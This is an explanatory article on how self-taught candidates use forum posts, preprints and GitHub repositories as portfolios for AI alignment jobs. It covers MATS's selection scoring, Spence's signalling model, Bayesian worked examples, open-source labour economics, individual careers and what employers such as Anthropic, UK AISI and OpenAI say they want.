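# Public write-ups and code repositories as hiring portfolios for alignment work

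## What is a public portfolio in alignment work, and where is it used?

A public portfolio is the published work that a job candidate cites as evidence of ability. Suppose a software engineer with six years in web development and no machine learning degree wants to move into AI alignment. In her evenings over one winter, she writes two posts on a discussion forum, one explaining someone else's paper and one reporting a small experiment of her own, and puts the experiment's code online. The posts and code are her portfolio, and she links to them in every job application.

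Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them safe. People also use the term loosely for technical AI safety jobs in general. Typical projects in the fellowship listing from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, include supervising systems that surpass human abilities, studying the internal workings of language models, and building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the problem (Anthropic, 2026).

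The engineer is a self-taught researcher, meaning she learned alignment research mainly outside a degree or a job in the field. Each of her posts is a write-up, a written account of a project, such as a blog post or a paper. Her post about somebody else's paper is a distillation, a clearer explanation of existing research that need not contain any new result. Her code is in a repository, a public folder that records every change. If she turned the experiment into a paper and posted it before peer review, it would be a preprint.

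### Where the work appears

The usual starting point is LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for readers of his essays on reasoning. Its stated purpose, according to its welcome page, is still better reasoning and decision-making. In practice, much of the site is about AI, and its guide for new users has a section for people who arrive because of AI.

The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective venue for researchers in the field. About 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021, according to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Others can submit a post for review, or publish on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote it to the forum. The two sites share a database, so a promoted post appears on both.

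The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and counts AI risk among its causes. Posts range from quick ideas to polished research. A moderator looks at each new user's first post before it appears, though the forum's stated reason is to prevent spam.

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share repositories. A visitor can read the code, download and run it, and look through the dated changes to see how the project developed.

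arXiv is a free archive of more than three million papers. CERN Courier (2026) calls it the long-standing main channel for circulating work in physics, mathematics and computer science before peer review. Volunteer moderators decide whether a submission belongs there, but nobody referees it. Since 21 January 2026 a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field; a university email address no longer suffices. The endorser should know the author or see the paper, and has no duty to check that the paper is correct. Our engineer would therefore have to find such a person, or stay with the forums.

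### Who reads a portfolio, and at what point

An employer cannot observe an applicant's ability directly and has to estimate it from what the applicant can show. A signal is anything the employer can observe that changes this estimate. For example, a recruiter might believe that one in ten applicants with the engineer's background could run a sound experiment on a language model. If the recruiter opens the engineer's repository and raises the estimate to three in ten, the repository is a signal. A credential is a formal mark of ability that an institution awards, such as a job title or a doctorate in machine learning. Credentials can also be signals, but the engineer cannot produce one on her own in her spare time.

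She can use the same three links in four ways, most obviously in a job application. For its full-time roles, Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience, which leaves room for people who learned outside a degree programme. She can also use the links to apply for a fellowship, which in this field is a paid, time-limited research programme with a mentor. MATS, which runs one of the largest, tells applicants that publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all help demonstrate research ability.

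A researcher may also seek a grant and work without an employer for a while. MATS lists Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund among the organizations that can fund independent research or training. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that researchers have a fairly clear route into the funders' networks, which is to publish an excellent paper and get a strong reference from a leading researcher. He thought founders of new projects have no such standard path.

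Finally, people use portfolios to approach possible mentors, either by cold email or through a programme such as SPAR, which matches people with supervisors for part-time research. SPAR advises applicants to name the actual tools, models and projects they have worked with, rather than writing "ML experience", and to cite papers that guide their interests. Its mentors each apply their own criteria, so they may value the same repository very differently.

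A formal application usually passes through several stages, and a portfolio can come up in any of them. In the first stage, the CV screen, a recruiter or, increasingly, a language model goes through many applications quickly and may do no more than skim the titles of an applicant's forum posts.

A work test is a task resembling the job, which the employer sets and judges as part of the application. For example, an employer might give the engineer a training script that produces bad results and four hours to find out why. She has to produce something new under known conditions, and her portfolio matters mostly as practice. MATS estimates that its coding assessment takes three to five hours, and Kidd described one mentor's research task that takes about ten. For its Residency, a separate programme, MATS offers shortlisted applicants either an interview or a paid work test.

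A candidate's published work can become the topic of an interview. Anthropic's fellowship process includes a research discussion alongside the technical interviews. An interviewer who has read the engineer's second post can ask why she chose that experiment, what she would change, and whether she overclaimed, meaning she stated a conclusion more strongly or broadly than her evidence allows.

In a reference check, people who have seen the candidate work can confirm which part of a joint project she did. Anthropic checks references alongside the initial application, while MATS collects the names of two referees at the start and contacts them in its second stage, only for selected candidates.

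Some employers end their hiring process with a limited trial period of real work before making any permanent offer. The Anthropic Fellows Program partly serves this purpose. It lasts four months and does not guarantee a job, but between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Fellows also add to their portfolios during the program, because they aim to finish with a public output. In one earlier cohort, more than 80% produced papers.

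### MATS and its selection process

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. It has published an unusually detailed account of how it chooses people, so it is the best available example of a portfolio going through a selection process.

The MATS programme lasts twelve weeks. For the winter 2027 cohort, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks, and housing, meals and travel. Each fellow has a mentor, often from a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, and a research manager who helps keep the project moving. Most fellows work on an independent project, agreeing its scope with their mentor in the first weeks, and present a poster at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a paid extension of six to twelve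 months, and more than 80% of applicants receive one. MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

Kidd described the selection process to Haimes as a "chain of trust". A committee of experienced researchers helps MATS choose the mentors. The mentors then choose the fellows, on the view that the person closest to the work can judge it best.

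For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review of applications before the mentors' review. About 2,200 people applied, and the selection process had three stages (MATS, 2026).

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and picked research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested which streams (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) might suit each person.

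In Stage 2 a language model scored each applicant's materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which 1,683 people had chosen, MATS combined the scores into a single number. The formula appears in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was a weighted average of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams in question, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

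The composite runs from 0 to 4. Suppose the engineer scores 2 for research skills, with adjacent experience, and 3 for soft skills. She also scores 4 for software engineering and 2 each for machine learning engineering and mathematics, which gives her 2.6 for technical execution. Her composite is 2.21, the sum of 0.85 for research skills, 0.91 for technical execution and 0.45 for soft skills. With the same research score, her composite would be 2.36 if her experience were directly relevant and 1.96 if it were distant.

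MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* describes other evidence that MATS gathered, including a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal, a measure of previous engagement with AI safety, and an exercise in ranking AI risks. About 400 applicants took a test of research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and judge which results matter. They received a score on each of the test's two parts and a label from "Exceeds" to "Below expectations". A further label, "Cheated", was used for misuse of AI tools.

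Roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score went on to Stage 3. (MATS counts 791 empirical-track applicants at this stage, including some it advanced by special decision.) Stage 3 applicants applied to particular streams, and the mentors reviewed and ranked them. MATS then made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Language models had done most of the reading before Stage 3, and whatever the engineer had published had to be reflected in a rubric score before a mentor would look at it.

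MATS has since changed the procedure. The winter 2027 application includes a 20-minute reasoning test, and a final matching step uses both applicants' rankings of streams and mentors' rankings of applicants.

Places at MATS have become much harder to get. In a comment under his LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gave an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022, the first programme with open applications, and 4.3% for summer 2025. The programme grew over those years, but applications grew faster. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

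The 4.3% rate counts everyone who entered the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, so about 120 offers come to 5.4%. The comparable earlier figure is the 7%, so the rate has fallen further rather than recovered from 4.3%.

### Correlation, R² and AUC

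MATS has kept scores and outcomes from five cohorts, and it reports how well the one matches the other in three statistics.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from -1, where one ranking reverses the other, through 0, where they have no relation, to 1, where they are identical. Say an employer ranks five candidates by their portfolios as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a year later their manager ranks them by their work as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The standard formula starts by squaring each person's change of place and adding the squares, which gives 4 here because four people moved by one place. It then multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), which is 120 for five people, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives ρ = 0.8, which means the two rankings agree closely.

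R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for in a given sample. Suppose mentors rate a group of fellows, and somebody tries to guess the ratings. If they guess the group's average for everyone, the squared errors add up to 20. If they guess from the fellows' application scores, the total is 15. Using the scores cuts the total by a quarter, so R² is 0.25, and the rest of the variation comes from things the scores do not capture. The same formula may do worse in another group, because a formula with many predictors and few people can fit chance patterns that will not recur.

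AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits outcomes with only two values, such as getting an offer or not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two applicants who later succeeded had scores of 9 and 5, and three who failed had 7, 4 and 2. Of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher score in all but one (5 against 7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

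## Why can public work persuade an employer, and whom has it helped?

Public work can inform an employer in two ways. First, it is a sample of the job. If the job is to run experiments on language models and write up the results, an applicant who has published an experiment has already done a little of that work, and the employer can see how well. Second, a good project takes an able person less time and effort than it takes others, so able people are more likely to have one to show.

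The engineer's experiment will help her most if it is close to the job and most other applicants could not have done it. A mathematics olympiad medal is very hard to win, but winning it involves no alignment research. A script that loads a model and prints its score on a standard test resembles part of the job, but almost any programmer could write it.

### When a costly signal works

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cost of this kind can separate able applicants from the rest. In his model, employers set wages based on what they can see before hiring. Applicants cannot change some visible traits, such as age, but they can acquire others, such as education, at a cost in money, effort and time. Spence calls only the traits they can acquire "signals". An applicant acquires a signal if the extra pay exceeds the cost. If the cost were the same for everyone, everyone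 would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, so the signal has to cost productive people less.

In Spence's numerical example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Reaching education level y costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2. The employer believes that everyone at or above some level y* is able and pays them 2. It pays everyone else 1. Any education short of y* or beyond it adds cost without raising pay, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly y*.

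- The less able choose nothing if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- The able choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

The employer's belief therefore comes true whenever 1 < y* < 2. If a research project replaces education and y* is 1.5, the project costs an able applicant 0.75. She is left with 1.25, which is more than the wage of 1 she would get without it. The project would cost a less able applicant 1.5 and leave him with 0.5, so he doesn't do it. In general, the reward must be larger than the project's cost to able people and smaller than its cost to everyone else.

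Any standard between 1 and 2 sorts people equally well, and a higher one only makes the able put in more effort. If employers came to expect three posts where one had been enough, the model implies they might learn nothing extra while applicants lost more evenings. The signal also leaves the less able worse off. Suppose they make up nine in ten applicants. Without a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.1. With the signal, the able end up with 1.25 and the rest drop to 1.

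Spence also pointed out that the same trait can be a signal for one job and not for another, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one kind of ability and not another. The engineer's six years in web development make a polished website easy for her to build, so an alignment employer learns little from it about whether she can design an experiment.

The education in Spence's example does not make workers any more productive, but three months of experiments on language models would teach the engineer something. She would therefore be a better candidate afterwards even if nobody read the result.

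### How far one project should move the estimate

Unlike the employer in Spence's model, a real employer remains uncertain about each applicant, because some able people publish nothing and some weaker applicants produce a strong project through luck or help. The employer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a project should count.

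Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 10% of them, or 100 people, are able to do it. Half of the able applicants can show a strong project, which makes 50 people. So can 5% of the other 900, which makes 45. The employer sees 95 strong projects, and 50 of them come from able applicants:

P(able | project) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

One project has raised the estimate from 10% to about 53%. An employer that hired on the project alone would still be wrong almost half the time, which is a good reason to hold an interview.

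In the example, 905 people have nothing to show and 50 of them are able, so the estimated chance that one of them is able falls from 10% to about 5.5%. An employer that interviewed only the people with strong projects would avoid 905 interviews but lose half of the able applicants.

The estimate depends most on how many of the less able can show a strong project. If 80% of the able had one instead of 50%, the estimate would rise only to 64%. If the share among the rest fell from 5% to 2%, it would rise to about 74%. The estimate falls when strong-looking work becomes easier to produce, because more of the less able can then show it. Galdin and Silbert note in a 2025 working paper, whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Real Work*, that language models have already made written content much easier to produce.

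A second project from the same person would raise the estimate from 53% to about 92% only if it were independent evidence, which it usually isn't. For example, if the first project looked strong because a friend did the hard part, that friend may well have done the same for the second.

### Two candidates for an interpretability job

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London research organization Apollo Research, made a practical version of this argument in 2023. He had applied for several AI safety jobs the year before, while doing a doctorate in machine learning, and found it harder to get one than he had expected. He then ran hiring rounds himself, and estimated that he held 70 to 100 interviews in a year.

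He imagined two candidates, A and B, for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Both have a decent background in machine learning, care about the organization's mission, and have good ideas for projects. Candidate B has also spent three months on an interpretability project with public code.

Hobbhahn argues that an employer can learn from every part of B's project. The employer can judge B's skills much more accurately by looking at the work itself. B then applied for a job in the same area, which suggests that B enjoyed the work and wants to continue. Finishing the project, releasing the code and writing a report also show productivity and endurance, which a list of ideas can't show. B has a three-month head start on the subject and could contribute sooner. Candidate A may be just as good in all these respects, but the employer can't tell. The two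 candidates share about five years of education, and most of the difference between them comes from the three months B spent on the project.

This is a thought experiment by one employer, and it leaves out where B's project came from. Hobbhahn wrote that working alone is possible but much harder than working with a mentor or collaborators, and he recommended programmes such as MATS for this purpose. If B did the project at MATS, B had help, and the employer also knows that MATS selected B. The comparison also dates from when AI tools could do much less of the three months' work.

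He gave one more reason to do a project, unrelated to employers. Several times he had felt sure a research direction was right for him, then found soon after starting that he did not enjoy it or was not good enough at it to contribute much. The engineer might discover the same thing in her second week, before giving up her job.

### Being found

Public work can also lead an employer to approach someone who has not applied. Hobbhahn reported that several people and organizations had invited him to apply for a position or asked for his help, and that almost all of them gave one of his public blog posts as the reason.

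When an employer finds a post and writes to its author, the post has produced a candidate the employer would not otherwise have had, and the author skips the CV screen. In the Bayesian example, by contrast, the portfolio raises the employer's estimate of someone who has already applied.

Companies have also recruited programmers through their public work. OpenUK, which represents open technology in Britain, describes developers whom companies headhunted, in some cases after searching public contributions on GitHub and the similar site GitLab. Its interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when demand was unusually strong. Many companies were setting up offices to manage open-source software and, lacking the experience themselves, wanted people who already worked on it.

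Hobbhahn was also doing a doctorate in the field, and he spent the winter of 2022–23 at MATS. His posts gave people a reason to write to him, but this background may have helped persuade them that it was worthwhile. A self-taught researcher with the same posts might have received fewer messages.

### What open-source work has done for programmers

Programmers have published their work for decades, and economists have studied whether doing so benefits them. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why skilled people would write software and give it away. They looked at four projects, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Some rewards were immediate, such as fixing a bug that was causing trouble at work, or having fun. Job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers came later.

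Lerner and Tirole grouped these later rewards as a signalling incentive. Drawing on earlier economic theory, they argued that the incentive is stronger when the relevant audience can see a person's performance, when effort makes a large difference to that performance, and when the performance reveals a lot about talent. People need an audience, so they are drawn to projects that are already popular, and Lerner and Tirole saw the same thing in academic research, where fields go in and out of fashion. They also noted that many open-source projects begin with a piece of code small enough for one person to write, so these projects are poor evidence of how somebody works in a team under direction.

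Studies of Apache contributors suggest that open-source work raised pay for some of them. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues) found no relation between programmers' wages and the number of contributions they made, but those ranked higher in Apache's merit-based system earned significantly more. *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013) followed programmers on three Apache projects for six years and put the difference at up to 18%, after adjusting for individual characteristics and other influences on pay.

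This is only partly encouraging for a self-taught researcher. Wages rose with rank, which is a judgement of merit within a respected project and so is much like a credential. The engineer's own repository comes with no such judgement. People who reach a high rank may also differ from other programmers in ways the statistics don't account for.

Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2025), in *Big Data and Bigger Firms*, had a better way to isolate the effect of visibility. GitHub profiles show a calendar of the user's activity, which covered only public code until 19 May 2016. GitHub then began to let users include their private contributions, which are mostly work for an employer. Visitors could see the number of these contributions but not their contents. The change immediately let productive people show that they were productive without having done anything new.

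The researchers linked GitHub records to employment histories for about 300,000 people in the United States. They measured each person's private contributions before the change and adjusted for the firm, because some firms generate more activity than others. People one standard deviation above average on this measure (high but not exceptional) became 5.2% more likely to move to a firm with over 1,000 employees, so about 105 moved for every 100 who would have moved otherwise. The researchers found no sign of this trend in the two years before the change, and it lasted for the three years after. Many of the moves from smaller firms were to more senior or better-paid jobs.

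The effect also appeared among productive people with less experience, less schooling or a degree from a university that wasn't highly ranked. This is the best evidence here that visible work can make up for a weaker credential. However, the information was a count of contributions to an employer's code rather than a judgment of a project that a candidate had chosen and polished. Everyone who benefited also already worked as a programmer.

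Other research shows that programmers act as if public work helps them get hired. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) studied about 22,900 GitHub users who had moved to a new place, about a third of whom also changed jobs. During their job search, the job changers wrote about 12% more public code than those who moved for other reasons, as we would expect if public code is partly meant for employers. The increase was concentrated in projects that raised the programmers' visibility and in well-paid programming languages, and other users starred and copied these projects less often.

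The 12% measures the job-changers' extra effort, not whether it helped them get hired. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found no such increase among people moving to the big technology companies. On whether public work helps, they cite one study, Pallais (2014), which found that detailed public records of performance on an online job marketplace improved workers' later employment, especially for the inexperienced.

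Employers themselves describe a higher standard. For *The Open Source Resume* (2025), researchers interviewed US hiring managers about entry-level jobs and wrote an agreement with each one. Each agreement listed the traits the manager wanted and how a student could demonstrate them in open-source projects, and the manager promised to interview some of the students who did so. Many of the traits, such as initiative, were not technical. The researchers concluded that open-source work may help students get a job, but only with sustained involvement in several areas.

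### Individual careers

Little of this concerns research jobs. For alignment work, much of the evidence about who has benefited is people's accounts of their own careers. These accounts are useful because they give the order of events, but they rarely include the employer's side.

Joseph Bloom, who leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, came to alignment from biology. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, an interview with his brother, he said he had earned degrees in computational biology and statistics, done machine learning work in a protein laboratory, and spent two years at a start-up, where he wrote software packages and published a paper. In 2022 an essay by Yudkowsky about humanity's poor chances of survival alarmed him, and a few months later he quit his job with a grant to retrain. He then spent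 two or three months deciding whether to work on AI or biological risks.

According to *Regranting in 2026*, Bloom had worked independently on interpretability for about six months when he received $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023, which paid for six more months. By the time of his progress report on Manifund, he had published a post with Jay Bailey on the internal workings of a small model that moves through a grid, and another with Matthew Watkins on how a language model represents spelling. He wrote in the report that neither post was especially popular on LessWrong, that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, and that he did not think it had advanced the field much. Some researchers liked the work but suggested that the slow progress might be a reason to change direction.

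He did, after checking with his two main funders. He turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces a person can interpret. He built his own library for training them and joined MATS, where the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda supervised him. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page, he wrote SAE Lens, a package for this kind of work. Before he went to the institute, Bloom also co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research.

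Bloom's software work seems to have done more than his posts to get him hired. While he was independent, he was one of two people maintaining TransformerLens, a popular interpretability package, and he led careers work at ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. When his brother asked what explained his success, he mentioned his years of start-up and engineering experience and the relationships he had built by helping Nanda with TransformerLens and Callum McDougall with ARENA. The library was public evidence of his skill, and it was also how he came to work with his future mentor. By the time he joined the institute, he had a start-up career, several grants, a well-known package and a place at MATS behind him, and we can't tell from the order of events which of them mattered most.

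Bailey, his co-author on the less popular venture, has also worked at the institute. In a testimonial for MATS, Bailey wrote that he had got significantly further in organizations' hiring processes since the programme. He credits the programme, which gave him contacts and knowledge as well as something to publish.

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model's activity and found features that were easier to interpret than those from other methods. They also identified which features caused the model's behaviour on a test task. MATS features the paper among its fellows' research, so the paper cannot show what the five would have achieved without a programme, even though they look like researchers outside the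 big companies who made their names with a preprint.

The clearest case for a blog post comes from a research lead at Timaeus, a small AI safety organization. The researcher had a doctorate in combinatorics, a couple of years as a software engineer at start-ups, and an introductory fellowship, but at the outset knew nobody in the field to ask for advice. The researcher had a personal website but no GitHub portfolio, because all of the earlier engineering work belonged to employers. The researcher found the Timaeus job on LessWrong, got it, and later learned that one of the blog posts had been fairly influential in the decision. That information comes from the employer, though at second hand. Neither a mentor nor a network seems to explain the result, but the doctorate might, and because the post was described as "fairly influential", the interviews may have mattered too.

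All of these people started with some advantages. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi came closest to starting with none, writing in his MATS testimonial that he had no academic background. After the programme he tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and he later co-founded a company. He too credits mentors and the people he met.

### The people who published and did not get a job

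All of these accounts come from people who succeeded, so drawing conclusions from them alone risks survivorship bias. MATS chose the testimonials on its website, and it had no reason to include someone who published posts, applied for jobs and wasn't hired.

Looking only at successful applicants can be misleading. Suppose 500 people apply for alignment jobs, 400 with a portfolio and 100 without. Employers hire 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, so 5% of each group gets a job and the portfolio makes no difference. But 80% of the people hired had a portfolio, and someone who interviewed only them might conclude that it was the main reason they succeeded. To see that the hiring rates were equal, the interviewer would also have to count the applicants who were rejected.

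Luck also affects who gets hired. Hobbhahn repeated a friend's comparison of job hunting to flipping coins that rarely land heads, where one head is enough. But he thought the process was mostly fair, because whenever he learned who had got a job he wanted, that person seemed a better fit. This is weak evidence, since it is easy to see why someone deserved a job once they have it. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that earlier research had not measured how much of a career is due to luck and how much to a lasting quality of the person, even for open-source programmers, whose careers leave detailed records.

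When asked about his success, Bloom similarly warned that he could imagine having received the same funding even if his ideas had been bad.

### Who can afford to publish

In Spence's model, a project signals ability because it costs able people less. But the cost of three months' work also depends on savings, children and working hours, which have little to do with ability. In the example with y* at 1.5, an able applicant with a full-time job and two small children might find that the project costs her twice as much, 1.5 instead of 0.75. Doing it would leave her with 0.5, less than she would get without it, so she skips it and the employer assumes she is less able. A less able applicant with a year's savings might find that the project costs him only 0.75, so he does it and the employer assumes he is able. A portfolio therefore partly measures spare time, and does so more when applicants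 differ more in how much they have.

The largest cost is usually lost pay. Lerner and Tirole noted that a programmer who works independently on open-source projects gives up the salary she could earn at a company or university, and that a student who does it on the side may take longer to finish a degree. Interpretability research also requires computing power. Bloom estimated that training one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, could take 12 hours at $3 an hour, and that a project might need a dozen, which would total about $400. He called this a lower bound and thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too small.

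Grants cover these costs for some people. Bloom had one when he quit his job, another after six months, and later a third that funded a further half year. Other applicants get none. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other causes, accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, counting those it rejected at first look (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*). An applicant with published work has more to show a funder, so the people who most need paid time to build a portfolio may be the least able to get it.

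Some people have time to publish their work but aren't allowed to. In *Judging Developers by GitHub Contributions*, a software developer who blogs as Automation Panda (2024) posted his GitHub calendar, which shows his activity almost stopping in August 2023. He had left an employer that kept its code in public GitHub repositories for one that kept its code private on a different service. He was writing more code than before, and arguably more serious code.

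An employer who applied the earlier arithmetic to him would wrongly lower its estimate because he had nothing recent to show. A missing project is evidence against an applicant only if an able person in the same position would probably have had one. GitHub's 2016 change helped people in similar situations a little by letting them show how much private work they did. It could not help him because his new employer's code was not on GitHub.

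## What do AI safety employers say they look for?

Employers have described what they want in job advertisements and in answers to three organizations that train or advise newcomers to AI safety. The answers seem to conflict. Some leaders urge applicants to do their work in public, while hiring managers say they learn more from a trusted colleague's opinion than from publications.

### Three inquiries into hiring

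The largest study was *Survey results* (2025) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations whom they expected to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare for a job, and which qualities were hardest to find.

The respondents strongly favoured working in public. They suggested showing projects, writing blog posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things, including with AI. They reasoned that employers need to know whether someone can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. A fair-minded comment on someone else's post may show that its writer is reasonable, but it gives very little evidence of whether she can fix a broken training script.

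The newsletter that reported the results doesn't give the number of the 38 who recommended publishing or the kinds of job they had in mind. Many of those jobs may not have been in research. These leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several respondents thought a short course or a fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI to get hired, but 80,000 Hours excluded technical research jobs from that advice.

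In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Fewer interviews were about governance than about technical work.

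According to Teichman, senior researchers are in short supply. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organization may be unable to hire more people. It therefore looks for someone who can work almost alone from the start. It also wants strong evidence before hiring, because a bad hire would use up supervision it can't spare. The interviewees got their best evidence from having worked with a candidate, or from a strong endorsement by a colleague they trusted. They learned much less from credentials, job interviews or even publications.

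The endorsement has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. Academic references had little value to these employers because, according to the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some large organizations had enough senior people to supervise newcomers but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers, so the shortage of supervisors wasn't the only barrier to hiring.

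The third inquiry is *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. BlueDot's staff spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. These managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They wanted a strong record, which could be years of professional experience or a few impressive projects.

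The second option should encourage our engineer, but BlueDot's example profiles set a high standard, and none describes a beginner with two good posts. The example research lead is a recognized expert with publications and a strong professional network. The example engineer has shipped good code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company or a fast-growing start-up. BlueDot built these profiles by combining several employers' wishes and offers them only as illustrations.

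Most of these employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they also look for motives other than pay. They want applicants who can explain in their own words why the work matters and, ideally, have already made career choices that reflect it. The engineer's evening experiments over the winter are a small example.

All three organizations have a stake in their findings. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and mentions the board's 300 or more AI safety vacancies in the same newsletter. BlueDot ends by recommending its free 30-hour course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal of motivation. MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring and ends with an appeal for donations. These interests don't make the findings wrong, since an organization that trains people has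 good reasons to ask employers what they need. But readers can't check the conclusions against the employers' original answers, and because the field is so small, some employers may have spoken to more than one of the three organizations.

### What employers write about public work

Anthropic's advice to applicants hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, had the heading "We value direct evidence of ability", and the company told applicants to put any interesting research of their own, insightful blog post or substantial open-source work at the top of their résumé. The 2026 version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats this advice, except that the blog post should now be "thoughtful" and the open-source contributions no longer have to be substantial.

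From this, the engineer can learn where to put her links so that someone skimming her application will see them, but not how much they will count.

According to both versions, about half of the technical staff have a doctorate, and about half had worked with machine learning before they joined. Some colleagues never went to college ("several" in the 2025 version, "plenty" in the 2026 one). The engineer has neither a doctorate nor machine learning experience, and these figures don't show how many of Anthropic's technical staff started out like her. The share could be anywhere from none, if everyone without a doctorate had machine learning experience, to about half, if the people without doctorates were the same people who lacked that experience.

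The figures also can't show how much a doctorate helps, because Anthropic doesn't say how many applicants have one. If a fifth of applicants did, those with doctorates would be four times as likely as the others to get a job, but if half did, a doctorate would make no difference. There isn't even a figure for how many staff have published blog posts or open-source work.

Anthropic's one piece of tactical advice for people like the engineer is to apply as an engineer. She will do better in those interviews, and she can still take part in research, because engineers co-author all the company's papers and are often listed first.

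Researchers on the interpretability team need more. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* calls for a strong record of scientific research in any field, plus some work on interpretability. A biologist with several papers and one small interpretability project fits that description better than the engineer. The team also wants people who like writing up their results, even when an experiment found no effect. If the engineer's method failed, a clear account of what she tried could still help her.

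Neel Nanda, who supervised Joseph Bloom at MATS, considers public research output the best credential a newcomer to interpretability can have. He argues that hiring managers have little information about candidates, who all want to look like a perfect fit, so evidence that is hard to fake counts most. If someone's published research is good enough, interviewers may only need to confirm that the person can code and run experiments, and to check for warning signs.

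The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) formally requires public work for at least one team. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a UK AISI job advertisement that closed in June 2026, requires both scientists and engineers applying to Bloom's team to have a record of relevant, high-quality work in the form of technical publications, blog posts or "other publicly visible contributions". Taken literally, this would exclude the developer whose new employer kept all his code private, however good he was. But the institute encourages people to apply even if they aren't sure they meet the criteria.

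For a job in misalignment research, OpenAI accepts important internal work as an alternative to publications and open-source projects, but it also wants at least four years' experience in a field such as security research or testing AI systems for weaknesses. For an alignment science job, it looks for a strong record of solving technical problems, for example in programming contests, mathematics contests or rigorous engineering projects. For a job in agent safety, OpenAI says that applicants need no previous safety or alignment experience.

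In a 2025 advertisement for a senior software engineer, METR described the ideal candidate as having at least seven years' professional experience, but said it would also consider people who could show equivalent expertise through open-source projects or portfolios.

The interpretability company Goodfire treats public code as an advantage, but not as a substitute for its required qualifications. Its *Research Scientist* posting requires a doctorate or equivalent experience, and lists open-source contributions only as a preferred qualification. For research engineers, it requires at least five years' experience and also lists open-source work as preferred.

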